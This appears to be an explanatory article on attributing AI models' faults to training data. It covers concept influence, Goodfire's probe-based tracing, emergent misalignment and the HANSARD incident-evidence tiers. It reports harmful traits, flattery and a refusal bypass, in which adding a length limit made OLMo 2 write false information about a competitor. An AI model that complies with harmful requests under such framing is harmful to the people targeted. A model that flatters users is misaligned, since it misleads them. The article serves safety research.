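An influence estimate can go wrong because the answer used as the query contains more than the fault. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a model that answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon. The answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When they scored the training data by its influence on the loss for this answer, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

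Their solution is to measure influence on a concept. They find a direction *v* in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree. In the influence function, they then replace the loss on the answer with

$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$$

where a(x) stands for the activations at one layer when the model processes the text x. The number is high when the activations point in the direction of the trait. The method therefore estimates which training examples strengthened the trait, not which ones made a particular string of words more likely. For the revenge answer, the top themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

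Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty. The faulty halves contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained two models, and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic their answers were. Removal substantially lowered the ratings in every case, and scoring the concept worked better than the standard influence function on all four datasets.

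They also tried two shortcuts that need no gradients. The simpler one, the vector filter, measures how far a training example's activations point along *v*. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, versus 1,170 for the full method. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil even when training on them makes a model act evil.

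On real data, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, but an evil rating of 0.8. The fault was small to begin with, so this is modest evidence about more serious faults.

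### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused a request to write false information about a competitor, but complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Because the OLMo project had published intermediate versions of the model, the researchers could trace the fault to preference training, the stage in which a model sees pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and learns to favour the accepted kind.

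The researchers measured the average difference in the model's activations between complying with and refusing such requests, using 150 prompts. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

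They then changed the data, repeated the preference training from the same starting point, and tested the model on 120 separate prompts. Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, much more than removing random pairs did. Ranking by a gradient method or a language-model judge was less effective at that size, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. The probe cost about $30 in computing, the gradient method $320, and the judge $500.

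This is strong causal evidence because the fault was real, the researchers changed only the data, and random removal served as a control. More than a third of the harmful behaviour remained, so the 30,000 pairs were not the whole cause.

Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. Goodfire takes this as a sign of systematic mislabelling. But a swap should reduce harmful answers more than removing the pairs would, whether or not the labels were wrong, because it trains the model towards refusal as well as removing the training towards compliance. The content of the top-ranked pairs is better evidence that the labels were wrong.

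Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out those from the four most problematic models reduced the fault by 84%. That is a useful repair but a poor reason to blame the makers of those four models. A model that wrote a compliant answer did not also label it as better than a refusal. If the labels were wrong, whoever designed the labelling is responsible, even though removing the four models' answers fixes most of the problem.

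### A cure is not always evidence of the cause

Epifano's experiments show how much the choice between deleting and changing data can matter. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then either deleted part of the bad advice or replaced it with correct answers to the same questions. When he kept all the bad advice, 28.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The table gives averages over three seeds.

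| Share of the bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice known to cause the fault barely helped, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that a small amount is enough. An investigator who saw only the "deleted" column might wrongly conclude that the advice had not caused the fault. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without changing their content left the rate at 29.6%, so the improvement probably came from correcting the content rather than from changing the wording.

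A repair can also succeed without addressing the cause. Epifano trained the faulty models for 107 more steps on different kinds of data. Correct answers to the original questions lowered the misalignment rate to 2.4%, correct answers to *other* medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary chat to 14.9%. So if a fault disappears after an engineer adds new data, that is no evidence of where the fault came from. The repair may also be incomplete. Epifano warns that misalignment can disappear on standard test questions and return when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

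Some behaviours may not come from any small set of training examples. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven traits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples for a trait generally reduced it no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

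When the researchers trained the model on coding problems alone, most of the traits still appeared. They suspect that the model had already learned to play a typical assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brought this out. However, the model did not learn to refuse harmful requests from the coding problems alone. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding data made refusals appear. Adding suspect data to a clean set is a valuable extra test because it can show that the data produces the behaviour, beyond showing that the behaviour weakens when the data is removed.

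These results come from a small-scale imitation of the real training, using 1% of the data. They still illustrate a risk in any investigation that stops at step 2, because a ranking always places some examples at the top, whether or not any small group of examples caused the fault.

### When the model creates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, what a model has already learned affects its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* therefore distinguishes two ways an investigator might measure the effect of one event, such as a user's feedback. *Replay* measures how the final model would differ if it had not learned from the event but the later data stayed as recorded. *Intervention* makes the same change but lets the altered model collect new data. The two effects are the same with a fixed dataset, but can have opposite signs in reinforcement learning.

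Suppose a chatbot flatters users half the time. It gets a thumbs-up for flattery, which raises the rate to 80%. It then answers one more user. If it flatters them, a reviewer notices and the next update eliminates flattery. If it answers plainly, the rate stays at 80%. In the recorded run, it happened to answer plainly.

| | Final flattery rate with the thumbs-up | Without it | Effect of the thumbs-up |
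|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded plain answer | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Intervention, on average | 0.2 × 80% = 16% | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | −9 points |

Replay attributes the final model's flattery to the thumbs-up. Intervention shows that the thumbs-up reduced flattery on average, because it made the reviewer more likely to catch the problem. Both calculations are correct. Replay explains the outcome of the recorded run, while intervention is a better guide to what would happen if the developer ignored such feedback in future.

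The paper proves that even the replay results for every possible continuation are not enough, in general, to work out the effect of an intervention. In the example, one would also need to know how often the altered chatbot would flatter the second user. A developer can calculate this from the model's own probabilities. The paper shows that recorded data is then sufficient, provided that the original model had some chance of giving every answer the altered one might give. The calculation fails if the model's state also affects the questions or the feedback in unknown ways, for instance if flattered users start asking for different things. The developer then has to rerun the training and collect new data.

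### Incident reports and graded claims

Regulators can require a report long before anyone finishes such experiments. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep operating records for high-risk AI systems and to report serious incidents within short deadlines. According to *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), companies must describe the causal link if they have established one or if one is reasonably likely. This link is between the AI system and the harm, so a company can usually describe it without knowing which training data was responsible. An early report could include an influence ranking as a lead, but retraining would normally have to come later.

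Sardianos and colleagues are concerned with incidents involving several AI agents, which may belong to different companies and share messages, tools and memory. No company then holds the whole record, and the agents under suspicion may have produced part of it. HANSARD is a design for recording such systems from outside, at points the agents can't avoid, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. It limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have:

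| Tier | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story that fits the record | Forming hypotheses |
| E1 | A sealed record from one outside recorder, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | Describing what happened and recommending fixes |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns showing that the harm depended on the event, with stated uncertainty | Claiming causation |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent recorders in separately controlled systems | Naming a responsible person or organisation |

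The company's preparations before the incident determine which tiers a finding can reach. Without sealed records, every finding stays at E0, however careful the investigation. Reaching E3 requires standing agreements between the organisations involved.

The reruns leave out one agent at a time and check whether the harm still occurs. This can miss a shared cause. If two agents would each have made the same fraudulent payment, leaving out either one changes nothing, just as removing one of two copies of a song does. HANSARD therefore also compares the effect of leaving out all the agents with the sum of their individual effects:

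$$\rho=\frac{v(\text{all})-\sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}$$

Here v is the reduction in the probability of harm. With the two interchangeable agents, v is 1 for leaving out both and 0 for leaving out either alone, so ρ is 1, and the harm came from the combination. If the payment needed both agents, leaving out either would prevent it, and ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Emergent misalignment resembles the case of the interchangeable agents, because removing any fifth of the bad advice does little but removing all of it eliminates the misalignment.

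Nobody has yet built or tested HANSARD. Its reruns may also be impossible when a supplier changes a closed model without notice, in which case Sardianos and colleagues would withhold E2. The tiers cover what agents do while running, not how developers trained them, but the same limits would suit training data. An influence ranking alone would support only a hypothesis. Goodfire's retraining, with its random control, would support a claim that the 30,000 pairs helped to cause the fault. Before anyone named the company that supplied the pairs, another team with its own access to the data and the model would have to get the same result.
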